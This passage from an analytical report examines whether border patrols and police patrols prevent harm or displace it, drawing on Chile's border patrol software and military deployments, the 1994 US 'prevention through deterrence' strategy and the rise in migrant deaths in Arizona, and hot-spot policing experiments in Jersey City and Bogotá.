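No such evaluation seems to have been published, and it is unclear whether officers ever followed the schedules. *Coordinating resources in Stackelberg Security Games* (Bucarey, Casorrán and colleagues, 2021) reports how fast the method runs and how closely its schedules match the intended probabilities. The abstract of a preprint of the same work, *Coordinated defender strategies for border patrols* (2021), adds another computational result, that the method solved a real border patrol problem.

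Carabineros are generally willing to use such tools. A separate crime-prediction program went into full operation in 72 of Chile's communes. The Chilean budget office has also funded an outside evaluation of other police patrols, *Evaluación de impacto patrullaje preventivo de Carabineros de Chile en áreas priorizadas* (Weinborn, Ariel and colleagues, 2024). The border software could in principle have been evaluated too.

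Without evidence that the software was used, nobody can attribute later changes at the border to it. Most of the recorded crossings were also outside the area it covered. The government's percentages imply that Colchane, in Tarapacá, the next region south, had more than nine in ten of the detected entries in the year to April 2025. If the software had pushed people from Arica to Colchane, its payoffs would not have shown the shift.

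### Crossings and deaths since 2021

Recorded irregular entries into Chile rose from 415 in 2010 to more than 23,000 by July 2021, according to Monitoreamos' *Migrante venezolano gravemente herido tras caer en zanja entre Chile y Bolivia*. Most of those entering were Venezuelan. *Chile Border Security* (2026), a market guide from the US International Trade Administration, gives an official figure of more than 56,000 for all of 2021. Many people crossed the plateau around Colchane, about 3,700 metres above sea level.

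In February 2021 Chile's interior minister confirmed the deaths of a 69-year-old Venezuelan man and a Colombian woman. The authorities suspected hypothermia, according to Diario La Región's *Venezolano muere de hipotermia en la frontera entre Bolivia y Chile* (2021). A 51-year-old Venezuelan died near Colchane the next month. According to the municipality, quoted in La Nación's *Drama*, he and a companion ran when they saw a vehicle's lights, and he collapsed a few metres on. If they thought it was a patrol, his death is close to the most direct form of displaced harm.

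Monitoreamos (2022) counted more than twenty deaths in 2021 and at least five in the first months of 2022. With 56,000 recorded entries in 2021, that year's rate was very roughly one death per 2,800 entries. Both deaths and entries are probably undercounted, since some bodies stay in the desert and some people cross unseen. The death count also doesn't distinguish people who chose a harder route to avoid the police from people who would have gone that way anyway.

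In February 2022 a patrol near Colchane found the body of a 32-year-old Colombian man, the third migrant death in the area that year, according to ALnavío's *Muere un tercer migrante este año en la frontera*.

Days earlier, the government had declared a state of exception in the border provinces, which brought in the military. Since February 2023, a decree has put soldiers on the border alongside the police. By April 2026 they had carried out 54,316 tasks, about three-quarters of them ground patrols. The Subsecretaría de Seguridad Pública compares the decree's first 1,150 days with the 1,150 days before it.

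| Crossing area | Neighbouring country | Change in detected entries |
|---|---|---|
| Chacalluta (Arica y Parinacota) | Peru | +49.3% |
| Colchane (Tarapacá) | Bolivia | −20.0% |
| Ollagüe (Antofagasta) | Bolivia | −96.5% |
| All three | | −15.4% |

The report gives no totals for these periods, but for the overall fall to be only 15.4 percent, Chacalluta must have had at least 6.6 percent of the earlier entries, and its increase must have offset at least a sixth of the fall at the other two. Detected entries by children and adolescents at Chacalluta rose almost fivefold.

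That sixth is not a reliable minimum for the diversion share, because 65 percent of the patrol tasks took place in Arica y Parinacota, and soldiers may have found more people at Chacalluta because they searched more there. The earlier period is also an awkward baseline because, according to the report, it includes both the pandemic restrictions of 2020, when few people crossed, and the peak of 2022.

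Detected entries are a doubtful measure of success. The report cites their fall as evidence that the decree works, and also credits the armed forces with increasing detection. Both could be true, but then actual entries would have fallen by more than the table shows. Researchers estimated the detection rate for poaching in Nyungwe, but nobody has done so for these entries.

The decree's stated aims include protecting people's physical safety. Soldiers have first-aid training, and the bases in Arica and Antofagasta have combat nurses. But the report's indicators are entries, entries by minors, and completed and refused returns across the border. It doesn't count deaths or the people soldiers treated. Ovando and Ramos (2026), in *Gobernanza Transfronteriza en la Región Andina del Cono Sur*, write that military border control in several South American countries shifts the focus from protecting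 people to protecting territory. The report's choice of indicators fits that description.

The report counts completed returns, which more than doubled, as a success. What happens to the people returned depends on conditions across the border. When Chile tightened its controls in 2023, R4V's *Medidas de seguridad ante riesgos en la frontera con Chile* (2023), a safety leaflet from a UN-backed aid network, warned migrants that they could be stranded at the border without water, food, shelter or transport.

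### The Border Shield Plan

José Antonio Kast became president in March 2026 after promising to stop illegal immigration, and announced the Border Shield Plan the same month. The plan combines trenches and other barriers with cameras, radar and drones. By 5 June the government had spent about $18.5 million and increased the military and police presence by 89 percent, according to the International Trade Administration. The government reports that clandestine entries in the first half of 2026 were 95 percent lower than a year earlier.

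Much of that fall came before the trenches could have caused it. Detected entries between January and 19 April were already down 85 percent on the same months of 2025, and Kast was not in office for the first two of those months. WRVO's *Chile's MAGA-inspired border control*, a report from Arica by the US broadcaster NPR, cites a regional police chief's figures of about 2,460 attempted entries there in 2024 and 1,746 in 2025. The election may have deterred some people before any digging began.

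The weekly changes that the Subsecretaría de Seguridad Pública published imply 26 detected entries in the week of 13 April, compared with an average of more than 1,000 recorded a week in 2021.

Where the others went is less clear. ACNUR's *Hoja informativa estadística* (2025), a fact sheet from the UN refugee agency, estimates that 85,000 people passed through Bolivia in 2025 on their way to Chile or Peru. It doesn't give separate figures for the two countries, so it cannot show how many people chose Peru because of Chile's patrols.

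Deaths have probably fallen too. If entries really fell by 95 percent, each remaining crossing would have to be twenty times as dangerous for total deaths to stay the same. But the plan's published results don't include a count of deaths, and people who took another route may have died in another country.

The trenches can injure people who try to cross. Monitoreamos reported that a Venezuelan man was badly hurt when he fell three metres into an earlier trench near Colchane while crossing at night with a group of about fifty. The new trenches are also three metres deep. The first two will be 11 and 7 kilometres long, on a border of at least 1,000 kilometres, and officials expect people to go round them. Kast's delegate in Arica told NPR that the government would have to keep watching where traffickers and smugglers cross.

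Patrols now also stop people who are trying to leave. WRVO reports that patrols in Arica y Parinacota blocked nearly 500 attempts to leave the country irregularly in the first four months of 2026, compared with 33 in all of 2024. In January, Peru's president rejected Kast's proposal for a humanitarian corridor for Venezuelans who wanted to go home. The Carabineros game has no payoffs for people leaving Chile, because all its routes start abroad and end inside the country.

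## The US border with Mexico since 1994

No published security game seems to have set patrol schedules on the US border with Mexico. The Border Patrol's planners still had to decide where to send agents while crossers watched and responded, and in 1994 they predicted that response in writing. Officials, medical examiners and volunteers have since recorded thousands of deaths along the border, so researchers can compare the prediction with what happened.

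### A plan that expected people to move

The forecast is in the U.S. Border Patrol's *Border Patrol Strategic Plan 1994 and Beyond* (1994), which introduced a strategy called "prevention through deterrence". Until then, the agency had spread new agents thinly along the whole southwest border. The plan was to put so many agents in the main corridors that people would think it futile to try crossing.

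The planners ranked the corridors by how much illegal traffic each carried and started with the busiest. The first phase covered San Diego and El Paso, the second Tucson and south Texas, the third the rest of the border with Mexico, and the fourth all other US borders. A planner who maximises apprehensions would also start with the busiest route, which is often one of the safer ones.

The planners aimed to maximise the apprehension rate, the share of crossers whom agents catch. As in the RAND simulation, using this rate avoids the problem with counting arrests alone, and the planners expected arrests to fall as their control improved. But they admitted that they had no reliable estimate of how many people got past agents, so they could not calculate the rate.

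The planners expected people to shift to other routes in every phase. With the usual routes disrupted, illegal traffic would be "deterred, or forced over more hostile terrain", where they thought crossing would be harder and enforcement easier. They also warned that people crossing remote areas could be "in mortal danger", but did not estimate how many might die as a result of the shift.

None of the indicators listed for judging whether each phase had worked is a count of deaths, though a few concern physical harm.

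| Phase | Area of main effort | Signs of success in where people cross | Signs of success in physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | San Diego and El Paso | Traffic shifts to other parts of the southwest border | Fewer serious accidents in the main area, including drowning and dehydration |
| II | Tucson and south Texas | Traffic shifts to other parts of the southwest border | Fewer serious accidents in the main area, including drowning and dehydration |
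| III | Rest of the southwest border | Fewer attempts there, more entries by sea | More violence at attempted entries |
| IV | All other US borders | As in earlier phases | As in earlier phases |

A death from dehydration would presumably count as a serious accident, but only if it happened in the area of main effort. Suppose accidents around San Diego fell from 40 a year to 10 while 60 more people died in the Arizona desert. In the first phase, the accident indicator would improve, and the extra traffic through Arizona would count as a second success. The planners had predicted the displacement correctly, but their indicators left out the harm it caused.

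In the second phase, deaths around Tucson would count against the strategy, because Tucson was by then part of the main effort. But the accident indicator is missing from the third phase, when agents would follow people into the remaining, often emptier parts of the border.

Many of the other indicators would be hard to fail. Arrests were supposed to rise at first and fall later, so either change could count as progress. So could higher smugglers' fees, more forged documents and more complaints from interest groups. These are reasonable signs that crossing has become harder, but they don't show how many people have given up trying to cross.

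A charitable reading is that the planners expected agents to find people in open country before the terrain killed them. That would have required enough agents along the routes people switched to, but the plan concentrated agents where people were ceasing to cross.

### The first signs of rerouting

The El Paso sector had already tried the new approach. In September 1993 its chief stationed every available agent in plain view along 20 miles of border next to Ciudad Juárez, an effort later named Operation Hold-the-Line. He estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 people had been crossing illegally each day and that his agents had caught one in eight. By February 1994 the sector estimated that crossings had fallen to about 500 a day.

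*Border Control* (1994), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some of the traffic seemed to have moved to Arizona.

| Sector | Arrests, fiscal year 1993 | Arrests, fiscal year 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso | 286,000 | 80,000 | −206,000 |
| Tucson | 93,000 | 139,000 | +46,000 |

The increase in arrests in Tucson is 22 percent of the decrease in El Paso, but this doesn't measure the share of crossings diverted, because agents can arrest the same person several times in a week and catch different proportions of crossers in different places. If they caught one in eight in El Paso in both years and one in four in Tucson, the increase in Tucson attempts would be 11 percent of the decrease in El Paso. If they caught one in sixteen in Tucson, it would be 45 percent. People may also have moved to other sectors, and some of the new arrivals in Tucson may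 never have planned to use El Paso.

Between fiscal years 1992 and 1993, arrests in San Diego fell by 34,000 while arrests in the other southwest sectors rose by 101,000. Dividing the rise by the fall gives a diversion share of about three, which is impossible because the share can't exceed one. Most of the increase elsewhere must therefore have had other causes.

Better evidence came from a 1994 study of El Paso for the US Commission on Immigration Reform, which GAO also describes. The researchers combined official statistics with interviews on both sides of the border. They found that the operation deterred many Ciudad Juárez residents who crossed to work or commit crimes in El Paso. It had less effect on migrants heading for the US interior, many of whom found another route.

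The diversion share therefore depended on who was crossing. Someone who lives in Ciudad Juárez can go home after a failed attempt, but a migrant from central Mexico may have spent a lot of money reaching the border and so have more reason to try another route. Crossings in a city could fall sharply, mostly because people gave up, even as enforcement pushed long-distance migrants into the desert.

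By 1997 the shift was much larger. GAO's *Illegal Immigration* (1997) compared southwest border arrests in the first halves of fiscal years 1993 and 1997. San Diego and El Paso's combined share fell from 68 to 33 percent. Tucson's share rose from 7 to 19 percent, and the combined share of the three south Texas sectors rose from 19 to 37 percent.

People also changed where they crossed within sectors. The share of the San Diego sector's arrests made by two stations on the shortest routes into the city fell from 61 to 39 percent. In Arizona, Nogales's share fell while that of Douglas, further east, rose. Arrest shares would also change if the Border Patrol moved its agents, but smugglers' behaviour and reports from the field suggested that crossings had shifted.

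Officials at the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), which then ran the Border Patrol, told GAO that the shifts were "interim effects" and did not mean the strategy had failed. That was consistent with the plan, but the officials had not expected people to try crossing the mountains east of San Diego, which they thought would act as a natural barrier. Traffic also reached Tucson and the McAllen sector of south Texas earlier than they had predicted.

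An INS intelligence conference in 1996 also cast doubt on the idea that hostile terrain would be easier to patrol. It reported many arrests in extremely desolate places and said the agency lacked the resources to catch people crossing them. Its report still advised against moving agents out of the cities, because the old traffic would return. That advice may have been right if the only aim was to keep people out of the cities, but if the agency also aimed to keep people alive, it would have had to consider how dangerous the new routes were.

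### Counting the dead

In an early study, researchers at the University of Houston collected records of migrant deaths in border counties from 1993 to 1996. GAO reports that they found no overall increase. However, deaths in remote areas had risen, apparently from exposure, so other deaths must have fallen by a similar number. Fewer migrants may have been hit by cars on city highways, which would be a benefit of moving crossings out of the cities.

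The period ended before much of the shift to Arizona had happened, and the local records were incomplete. Still, GAO's list of possible indicators included deaths, which might fall where the government fenced off dangerous highways and rise where enforcement in cities pushed people into mountains or deserts. Nobody was collecting these figures systematically along the border. The INS also had no plans to study directly how many people decided not to migrate, although the strategy's purpose was to deter them.

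The Border Patrol began publishing its own yearly counts for the border in fiscal year 1998. The rounded figures below show how much of the change occurred in the agency's Tucson sector, which covers most of the Arizona border.

| Fiscal year | Deaths, whole border with Mexico | Deaths, Tucson sector | Arrests, Tucson sector | Tucson deaths per 100,000 arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 260 | 10 | 390,000 | 3 |
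| 2000 | 380 | 70 | 620,000 | 11 |
| 2005 | 490 | 220 | 440,000 | 50 |
| 2010 | 370 | 250 | 210,000 | 120 |

The Tucson sector's share of recorded deaths rose from about 4 percent in 1998 to two-thirds in 2010. Over the same period, recorded deaths along the whole border rose by about 40 percent while arrests fell by about 70 percent, so the increase in Tucson was not only a shift of deaths from other sectors.

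The last column is only a rough guide to the risk of crossing, partly because the ratio of arrests to crossings changes. If agents caught a larger share of people in 2010 than in 2000, crossings fell by more than arrests did, and the risk per crossing rose by more than the table suggests. But county officials and the Border Patrol probably became better at finding and recording bodies. Better recording could explain part of the fortyfold increase in deaths per arrest, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

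The counts can also miss deaths displaced to other areas. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) explains that since 2017 the Border Patrol's programme for reducing deaths has counted only those inside a "target zone", initially 45 counties on or near the border with Mexico. If a person walks around a highway checkpoint and dies beyond the zone, the programme does not count the death, though some sectors record such cases in a separate system.

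In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told the Border Patrol to include migrant deaths that other organisations had found, and the Border Patrol revised its guidance. It counted nearly 900 deaths in fiscal year 2022, but part of any increase around that time may reflect more complete records. The Border Patrol changed its recording system again in March 2026, and GAO says it is too soon to tell whether that will affect the figures.

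The campaign group No More Deaths tries to fill these gaps with its *US-Mexico Border Death Database*. The database combines the Border Patrol's data, which the group calls very flawed, with records from medical examiners, sheriffs and other local officials from 1998 to October 2026. It still cannot include bodies that nobody has found.

Counts of recorded deaths are especially likely to mislead when patrols push people onto more remote routes, where bodies may go undiscovered. The recorded number can fall while the true number rises, as it can with snares when poachers move them to places where rangers find fewer of them. Recorded deaths can also rise when actual deaths have not, because a new volunteer group searching an old route may find the remains of people who died there years ago.

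### Patrols meant to save lives

In 2003 the Border Patrol tried to reduce deaths in the desert west of Tucson. LatinNews' *'Lifesaving' drive diverts migrant flow elsewhere* (August 2003) reports that the agency sent more agents and air patrols to the area, installed rescue beacons and set up camps beside the busiest routes. Television and radio advertisements in Mexico warned people about smugglers and the climate.

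LatinNews reported that migrants responded by crossing in less guarded places. By August the Tucson sector had recorded 110 deaths that fiscal year, 30 of them in southeastern Arizona. LatinNews calls the increase there an apparent "direct consequence" of the deployment but gives no figure for earlier years, so its figures cannot show how many of the 30 people would have crossed further west without the extra patrols.

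Even if all 30 had moved because of the patrols, the operation could still have saved lives, because it put agents on one of the most dangerous routes on the border. If 1,000 people leave a desert where one in 500 dies and cross somewhere with half that risk, deaths fall from two to one, although the second place has a death it would not otherwise have had. The result depends on whether the new route is safer. LatinNews says that people avoiding patrols often choose harsher ground, in which case a patrol that saves lives where it operates could still raise the total number of deaths.

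The Tucson sector recorded about 135 deaths in each of 2002 and 2003, so the operation may have had no effect or may have prevented an increase. The case does show that an agency's better motive alone does not prevent displacement, because crossers respond to the chance of meeting an agent, and many will avoid one who has come to rescue them.

Patrols and equipment can also help people without diverting them elsewhere, if those people want help at that point. In fiscal year 2024 the Border Patrol reported 3,302 rescue events involving 5,679 people, and linked 70 rescues to its beacons. Nobody knows how many of those people would have died without rescue. GAO found that the agency had never reported to Congress how often people activated each beacon or what had gone wrong, although a 2019 law requires it.

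The agency's evaluation of the programme was due by September 2026, but it concerns whether staff follow procedures. A separate evaluation of whether the programme meets its aims was still being planned. It would need to include areas without beacons, since fewer deaths around a beacon could mean that people had started walking elsewhere.

### Fences and walls

Displacement is easier to study with fences because they stay in one place and have known completion dates. Allen, Dobbin and Morten (cited in the discussion of border models) found that the barriers built between 2007 and 2010 changed migrants' routes far more than their decisions to leave Mexico. The two versions of their paper give different estimates of how many people stayed home.

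The model compares the costs of many possible routes, which is an advantage over counting arrests at one fence. It does not estimate deaths, but if few people stay at home and many change route, the diversion share is more likely to exceed the break-even value above which total deaths rise.

*Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* addresses deaths more directly by comparing Arizona before and after the Secure Fence Act of 2006, which authorised hundreds of miles of new barriers. It concludes that fencing lengthened journeys and made them deadlier, which is consistent with the rise in Tucson's deaths per arrest. Any comparison around 2006 is difficult because so much else changed. The Border Patrol hired thousands of agents, the recession of 2008 reduced the demand for migrant workers, and the people who still attempted the journey may have differed from those who stopped. Fewer crossings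 would more easily explain a fall in deaths than a rise, so the recession alone probably doesn't explain why journeys became deadlier.

Barriers can also injure people who don't change their route. Around 2019 the government replaced much of the fencing near San Diego with a wall up to 30 feet high. Liepert and colleagues reported in *JAMA Surgery* in 2022 that the trauma centre at the University of California, San Diego, admitted 67 people after falls from the barrier in the three years before the change and 375 in the three years after it. Deaths from falls rose from none to 16.

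Some people went around the wall by sea. Another team from the same university reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that one migrant drowned in the Pacific near San Diego between 2016 and 2019, and 33 drowned between 2020 and 2023. These drownings are displaced harm if the people would otherwise have crossed on land, whereas falls from the wall are a direct effect of the barrier, since those people tried to cross in the same place by the same method.

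Neither study measured how many people attempted to cross, and attempts increased sharply in 2021. From March 2020 the government also expelled many people to Mexico within hours under a public health order, which encouraged them to try again. These changes would have increased falls and drownings even with the old wall. But only a very large rise in attempts could explain a fivefold increase in admissions, and the doctors also found that the injuries had become more severe, as one would expect from a longer fall.

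If the higher wall deterred enough people, it could still have prevented more deaths elsewhere than it caused in San Diego. Researchers cannot measure this from hospital data alone. They would need to follow the same population of potential migrants across several routes, including those who stayed at home.

### Surveillance towers

A surveillance tower raises the chance that agents will reach people crossing within its view, but it does not physically block them. Guides and repeat crossers can learn the limits of that view. In a security game, a tower adds coverage only to the area within its view, so crossers should respond by taking routes outside it, such as behind a ridge.

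In *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary "Funnel Effect" on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (2019), Chambers, Boyce and colleagues studied whether migrants changed routes in response to SBInet, a network of camera and radar towers in southern Arizona whose wider rollout the government cancelled in 2011. They used a terrain map to work out which ground was visible from the towers and how much energy it would take to walk different routes. They then compared the results with where searchers had found human remains before and after the towers were built. The locations of remains had shifted towards more strenuous routes outside the towers' view.

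This is fairly direct evidence about route choice, because it comes from places within a single region. But remains show where people died, which is not necessarily where most people walked. If the hidden routes were more dangerous, a few extra walkers could have led to many extra deaths there. Agents watching the cameras may also have rescued people in view of the towers, so that a larger share of deaths occurred out of view. Either way, the danger became more concentrated beyond the cameras, but rescues could have had this effect even if nobody changed route.

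Newer towers use AI. Customs and Border Protection, now the Border Patrol's parent agency, said in 2020 that it planned to have 200 "autonomous surveillance towers" by 2022. Radar detects movement, a camera turns towards it, and software classifies the object as a person, animal or vehicle before alerting an agent. Nobody has to watch the screen continuously, so one agent can monitor a larger area.

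Better recognition makes a tower more likely to detect people within its view, but crossers who know where that view ends still have reason to avoid it. They could have even more reason, since the tower misses fewer people. The evidence from SBInet therefore probably applies to the new towers, at least in the direction of the effect. Unlike the older towers, some of the new ones can be moved, which makes their coverage harder to learn. The agency could place these where people are most likely to die and send help to anyone they detect. The 2003 deployment suggests that it would then have to check where people went next.

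### The fall in 2025

The best case for strong deterrence comes from 2025. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, recorded 409 migrant deaths in the Americas that year, according to the German broadcaster DW. That was the lowest total since its records began in 2014 and about a third of the more than 1,200 recorded in 2024. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, the IOM said the main reason was probably that fewer people had attempted dangerous routes.

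Crossings fell between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, as Border Patrol arrests on the border with Mexico dropped from about 1.5 million to about 240,000. Arrests would not have dropped like this if people had only moved from one route to another, as many did in the 1990s. For deaths to stay at the same level, the average crossing would have had to become about six times as dangerous.

The 1994 planners anticipated this possibility. They argued that small increases in enforcement would not deter people in proportion, and that only an overwhelming level would. Closing one route while another stays open encourages people to switch, but if every route becomes unattractive at once, staying at home may be the best remaining option, even for someone who would have accepted a harder walk.

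But patrols were only part of what changed in 2025. The Mixed Migration Centre's *Keeping track in the Americas* (2025) reports that the US government also suspended most of its protection pathways, including the CBP One app, which asylum seekers had used to book appointments at official crossings. It also carried out a large programme of raids and deportations inside the country. Someone who expects to be refused asylum or deported has less reason to start the journey, however many agents are in the desert. The fall in deaths is therefore only weak evidence about what patrols alone can do, though it is good evidence that fewer journeys can save lives.

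### Fewer deaths and fewer records

Poorer recording could explain some of the fall. At a briefing in February 2026, a UN spokesperson said the worldwide decline in recorded deaths also reflected restricted information and less money for organisations that document them. In April the IOM said aid cuts and restrictions on information were making more missing migrants "invisible" (Euronews, 2026).

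The IOM also said that crackdowns on humanitarian groups were making deaths harder to track (L'Orient Today, 2026). So far, later additions have raised its worldwide total for 2025 by only 3 percent, from 7,667 in February to 7,904 in April, although regional figures may change by more. Even if the count for the Americas doubled, it would still be about a third below the 2024 total. Missing records could easily exaggerate the fall, but a very large number would have to be missing to account for all of it.

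There is one reason to take that possibility seriously. Unomásuno's *Repuntan muertes y desapariciones de migrantes en frontera con EU* (2026), a Mexican newspaper report, used IOM data to count 16 deaths and disappearances on the border between January and July 2026, up from 11 in the same months of 2025. Yet Bregel's *Remains of 19 migrants found in Southern Arizona in July* (2026) reported that searchers in southern Arizona recovered the remains of 19 migrants in July 2026 alone, the most in any month for two years.

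The newspaper may have used only part of the IOM's data, or the records from Arizona may not have reached the IOM yet. Its figure of 1,178 deaths on the border since 2014 is also too low to be complete, because the Border Patrol counted nearly 900 in a single year. If the 2025 total for the Americas left out all 102 bodies that Arizona recorded that year, adding them would raise it to 511, still less than half of the 2024 figure.

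### Whether the danger moved

The figures for 2025 do not suggest that the fall in deaths at the US border came from people dying further south instead. UN Mexico reports that northbound crossings of the Darién Gap, the jungle between Colombia and Panama, fell by 99 percent. There were fewer than 75 a month from April onwards.

The Pan American Health Organization's *Situation Report* (2025) counted 183 deaths between South America and Mexico's northern border in the first quarter of the year. The count had reached 252 by the end of June, which implies 69 deaths in the second quarter. Deaths from extreme environmental conditions rose from 17 in the first quarter to 32 in the second, perhaps because of summer heat, but drownings fell from 59 to 15. Late reports may change these figures, and a single quarter is a short time, but the figures show no sign of a large shift in deaths to the southern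 part of the route.

Other harms may have moved. The IOM's release for its annual report, IOM (2026), says that thousands of migrants worldwide were stranded in border areas with little access to shelter or health care. It also argues that lower arrivals in some regions reflect changing journeys rather than less pressure to migrate. That describes Panama poorly, since very few people there were still travelling north, but it is a useful warning about what a count of border deaths leaves out. Someone who stays at home to avoid the journey may face the violence that made them want to leave, and if they die there, their death will not appear in any migration record.

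Total deaths and the risk of each crossing can also move in opposite directions. Recorded deaths in the Americas fell by about two-thirds, while arrests at the US border fell by 84 percent, so deaths per arrest roughly doubled. The comparison is crude because the two figures cover different areas and slightly different months. More importantly, many people who crossed in 2024 surrendered to agents to ask for asylum and never tried to walk through the desert.

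Suppose 900 people cross near a road, where one in 10,000 dies, and 100 cross a desert, where one in 500 dies. If the 900 stop coming, expected deaths fall from 0.29 to 0.2, but the average risk per crossing rises almost sevenfold, even though nobody's journey has become more dangerous. The death rate would also rise if a crackdown pushed people onto worse routes, so a rise alone does not prove that it did.

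Arizona may be an example of either process. By October 2026 crossings there had fallen, but deaths were no longer falling with them. *Fewer migrants are crossing the Mexico-Arizona border* (Queiroz Fonseca, 2026) reports that searchers had recovered 89 migrants' bodies by 21 October, compared with 102 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 110.

Vargas (2026) reports in *Migrant deaths rise in Arizona desert despite fewer border crossings* that the director of Humane Borders, a group that puts out water in the desert, attributes the deaths to increased enforcement. That is plausible, given what happened in Tucson after the 1990s. But the people still crossing in 2026 may also have been those who would have used the desert anyway, and some of the bodies may be those of people who died in earlier years. To separate these explanations, investigators would need dates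 of death and some idea of which routes people had used before.

They would also have to account for changes in humanitarian aid along the routes. Humanitarian groups warn that closing water stations in the desert could lead to more deaths (Migoya, 2026, *Border deaths persist even as fewer cross*). If a station closes on a route that people already use, deaths there could rise even if patrols and routes stay the same.

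## Experiments on whether policing prevents crime or moves it

No agency seems to have randomly assigned patrols to stretches of a border, so researchers there have to separate the effect of patrols from everything else that changed at the time. City police have been more willing to experiment, mostly with hot-spot policing, sending extra patrols to the few streets with the most crime. Most studies have found that offenders don't respond by moving to the next street, or that only some do, but the largest experiment is less reassuring.

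### Looking in the next street

David Weisburd and others designed a 2006 study in Jersey City, New Jersey, to test this objection. Police concentrated on two small areas, one known for street prostitution and the other for drug dealing, while observers recorded what happened there and in the surrounding blocks. Offending fell in the surrounding blocks too, and Braga and Weisburd (2020) cite the study as evidence of diffusion of benefits. Interviews with offenders suggested that few had moved because women selling sex relied on familiar streets and clients, and dealers were wary of corners that belonged to other dealers.

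Many other studies look for displacement in a similar way. Researchers mark out a ring, usually one or two blocks wide, around the patrolled area. They compare the change in crime in this ring, called a catchment area, with the change in a similar place too far away for the patrols to affect.

Comparison with a distant area can show that an apparent net reduction in crime was not caused by the patrols. Suppose crime falls from 100 to 60 on a patrolled street and rises from 200 to 210 in the ring around it. Alone, these figures suggest that the patrols removed 40 crimes from the street and moved 10 of them to the ring. But if crime fell by 10 percent in the distant area, there would probably have been 90 crimes on the street and 180 in the ring without the patrols. The patrols then reduced crime on the street by 30 and increased it in the ring by 30, so they prevented none overall.

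Reviewers who have pooled these studies are fairly optimistic. Braga and Weisburd report that a Campbell Collaboration review found that hot-spot policing reduces crime without pushing it into nearby areas, which often improve as well. The review's 2019 edition covered 65 studies, 27 of them randomised. Another review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, describes displacement as "rarely total".

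The most recent of these reviews, *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024), pooled 56 studies of policing aimed at social and physical disorder. Crime fell in the targeted areas and around them. The biggest reductions came from working with residents to change conditions at the hot spots, while aggressive enforcement against minor offences had no significant effect. This suggests that what officers do at a hot spot matters as well as how long they spend there.

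Guerette and Bowers looked at a wider range of measures in 2009 and found more mixed results. Across 102 evaluations, about a quarter of the results pointed to displacement and about a quarter to diffusion of benefits, according to *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019).

Blattman and colleagues also doubt that the hot-spot studies can show whether policing prevents crime or moves it. The typical study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some looked for displacement only after the extra patrols had ended. Checking for displacement only within one or two blocks of a hot spot would miss a thief who prefers a busy shopping street half a mile away to a quiet one round the corner. Among nine of the better and larger studies, six reported diffusion and three reported displacement.

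In some cases, crime does seem to have moved. In London's Operation Menas, officers patrolled bus stops for 15 minutes three times a day. *To catch a thief* (Bandyopadhyay, Cabrales and Das, 2026) reports that bus drivers recorded 37 percent fewer incidents, while victims reported 25 percent more in nearby areas. The two percentages come from different groups of people and are based on different starting totals, so they don't show whether crime fell overall.

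### Doubling patrols in Bogotá

Blattman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with the police and city government of Bogotá in 2016. The city has 136,984 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. The researchers and police picked 1,919 segments with relatively high crime. A lottery assigned 756 of these to extra patrols for eight months and 201 to better municipal services, mainly rubbish collection and street light repairs. Seventy-five segments received both.

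In the experiment, officers spent an average of about 92 minutes a day on each street without extra patrols and 77 minutes more on each street chosen to get them. They carried out their normal duties there, such as checking identity documents and searching people. The city hired no extra officers, but at most two of the roughly 130 streets in each patrol area got extra patrols, so the others lost only about a minute a day each. Arrests did not rise, so any effect came from deterring or displacing offenders, not from locking them up.

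It is difficult to compare patrolled streets with unpatrolled ones in a dense city. Suppose two streets start with the same amount of crime, and patrols on one push 10 crimes onto the other. The unpatrolled street now has 20 more crimes than the patrolled one, so a simple comparison would wrongly show that the patrols prevented 20 crimes, when they prevented none. Statisticians call this interference, because the treatment of one street affects the result on another.

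Blattman and colleagues divided untreated streets into those within 250 metres of a treated street, those 250 to 500 metres away and those more than 500 metres away. They found no clear difference between the outer two groups, so they combined them into one comparison group.

Sorting streets by distance caused another problem. Streets in the crowded centre fall within 250 metres of a treated street in almost any random assignment, while isolated streets rarely do. If the centre has more crime for other reasons, the difference will look like displacement. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to streets that had been unlikely to end up in their group.

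Neighbouring streets also often end up in the same group, so thousands of streets provide only as much independent information as a few dozen clusters. These clusters have no fixed boundaries, and the usual formulas for uncertainty make the results look too precise. The researchers therefore simulated the lottery thousands of times, assuming that the treatment had no effect, and counted how often chance alone produced an estimate as large as the real one. In a simpler analysis without these corrections, displacement looked much larger and was highly statistically significant.

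The table shows the estimated change in reported crimes per street over the eight months.

| Streets | Number | All crime | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With extra patrols | 756 | −0.098 | −0.033 | −0.066 |
| Within 250 m of extra patrols | 52,095 | +0.017 | +0.015 | +0.001 |
| With better services | 201 | −0.133 | −0.084 | −0.050 |
| Within 250 m of better services | 21,286 | +0.002 | +0.011 | −0.009 |
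| Net change across the city | | +813 crimes | +990 crimes | −177 crimes |

The extra patrols cut crime on the chosen streets by an estimated 13 percent, or 74 crimes. Crime rose only slightly on each nearby street, but there were so many of these streets that the increases added up to 872 crimes. When the municipal services are included, reported crime rose by about 2 percent across the city. These estimates are uncertain, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the net change runs from a fall of 583 crimes to a rise of 1,720.

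The estimated increase, nearly twelve nearby crimes for each one the patrols prevented, is also too large to be displacement alone. Offenders who move to less profitable streets might commit more crimes to make up the difference, but they are very unlikely to commit twelve times as many.

If every prevented crime had moved to a nearby street, crime there would have risen by only 0.0014 per street. The experiment could not reliably distinguish even an increase twelve times that size from zero, so it could not measure the diversion share, despite having data on every street in a city of 8 million people.

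Blattman and colleagues conclude that the programme did not reduce crime in the city by more than 2 or 3 percent. This result is weaker than it sounds, because even ending all crime on the 882 treated streets would have reduced the city's total by less than 2 percent. Comparable untreated streets averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months, which implies about 655 crimes on the treated streets without the programme. The result is mainly evidence against a large diffusion of benefits, which the city had hoped for.

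### Theft and violence

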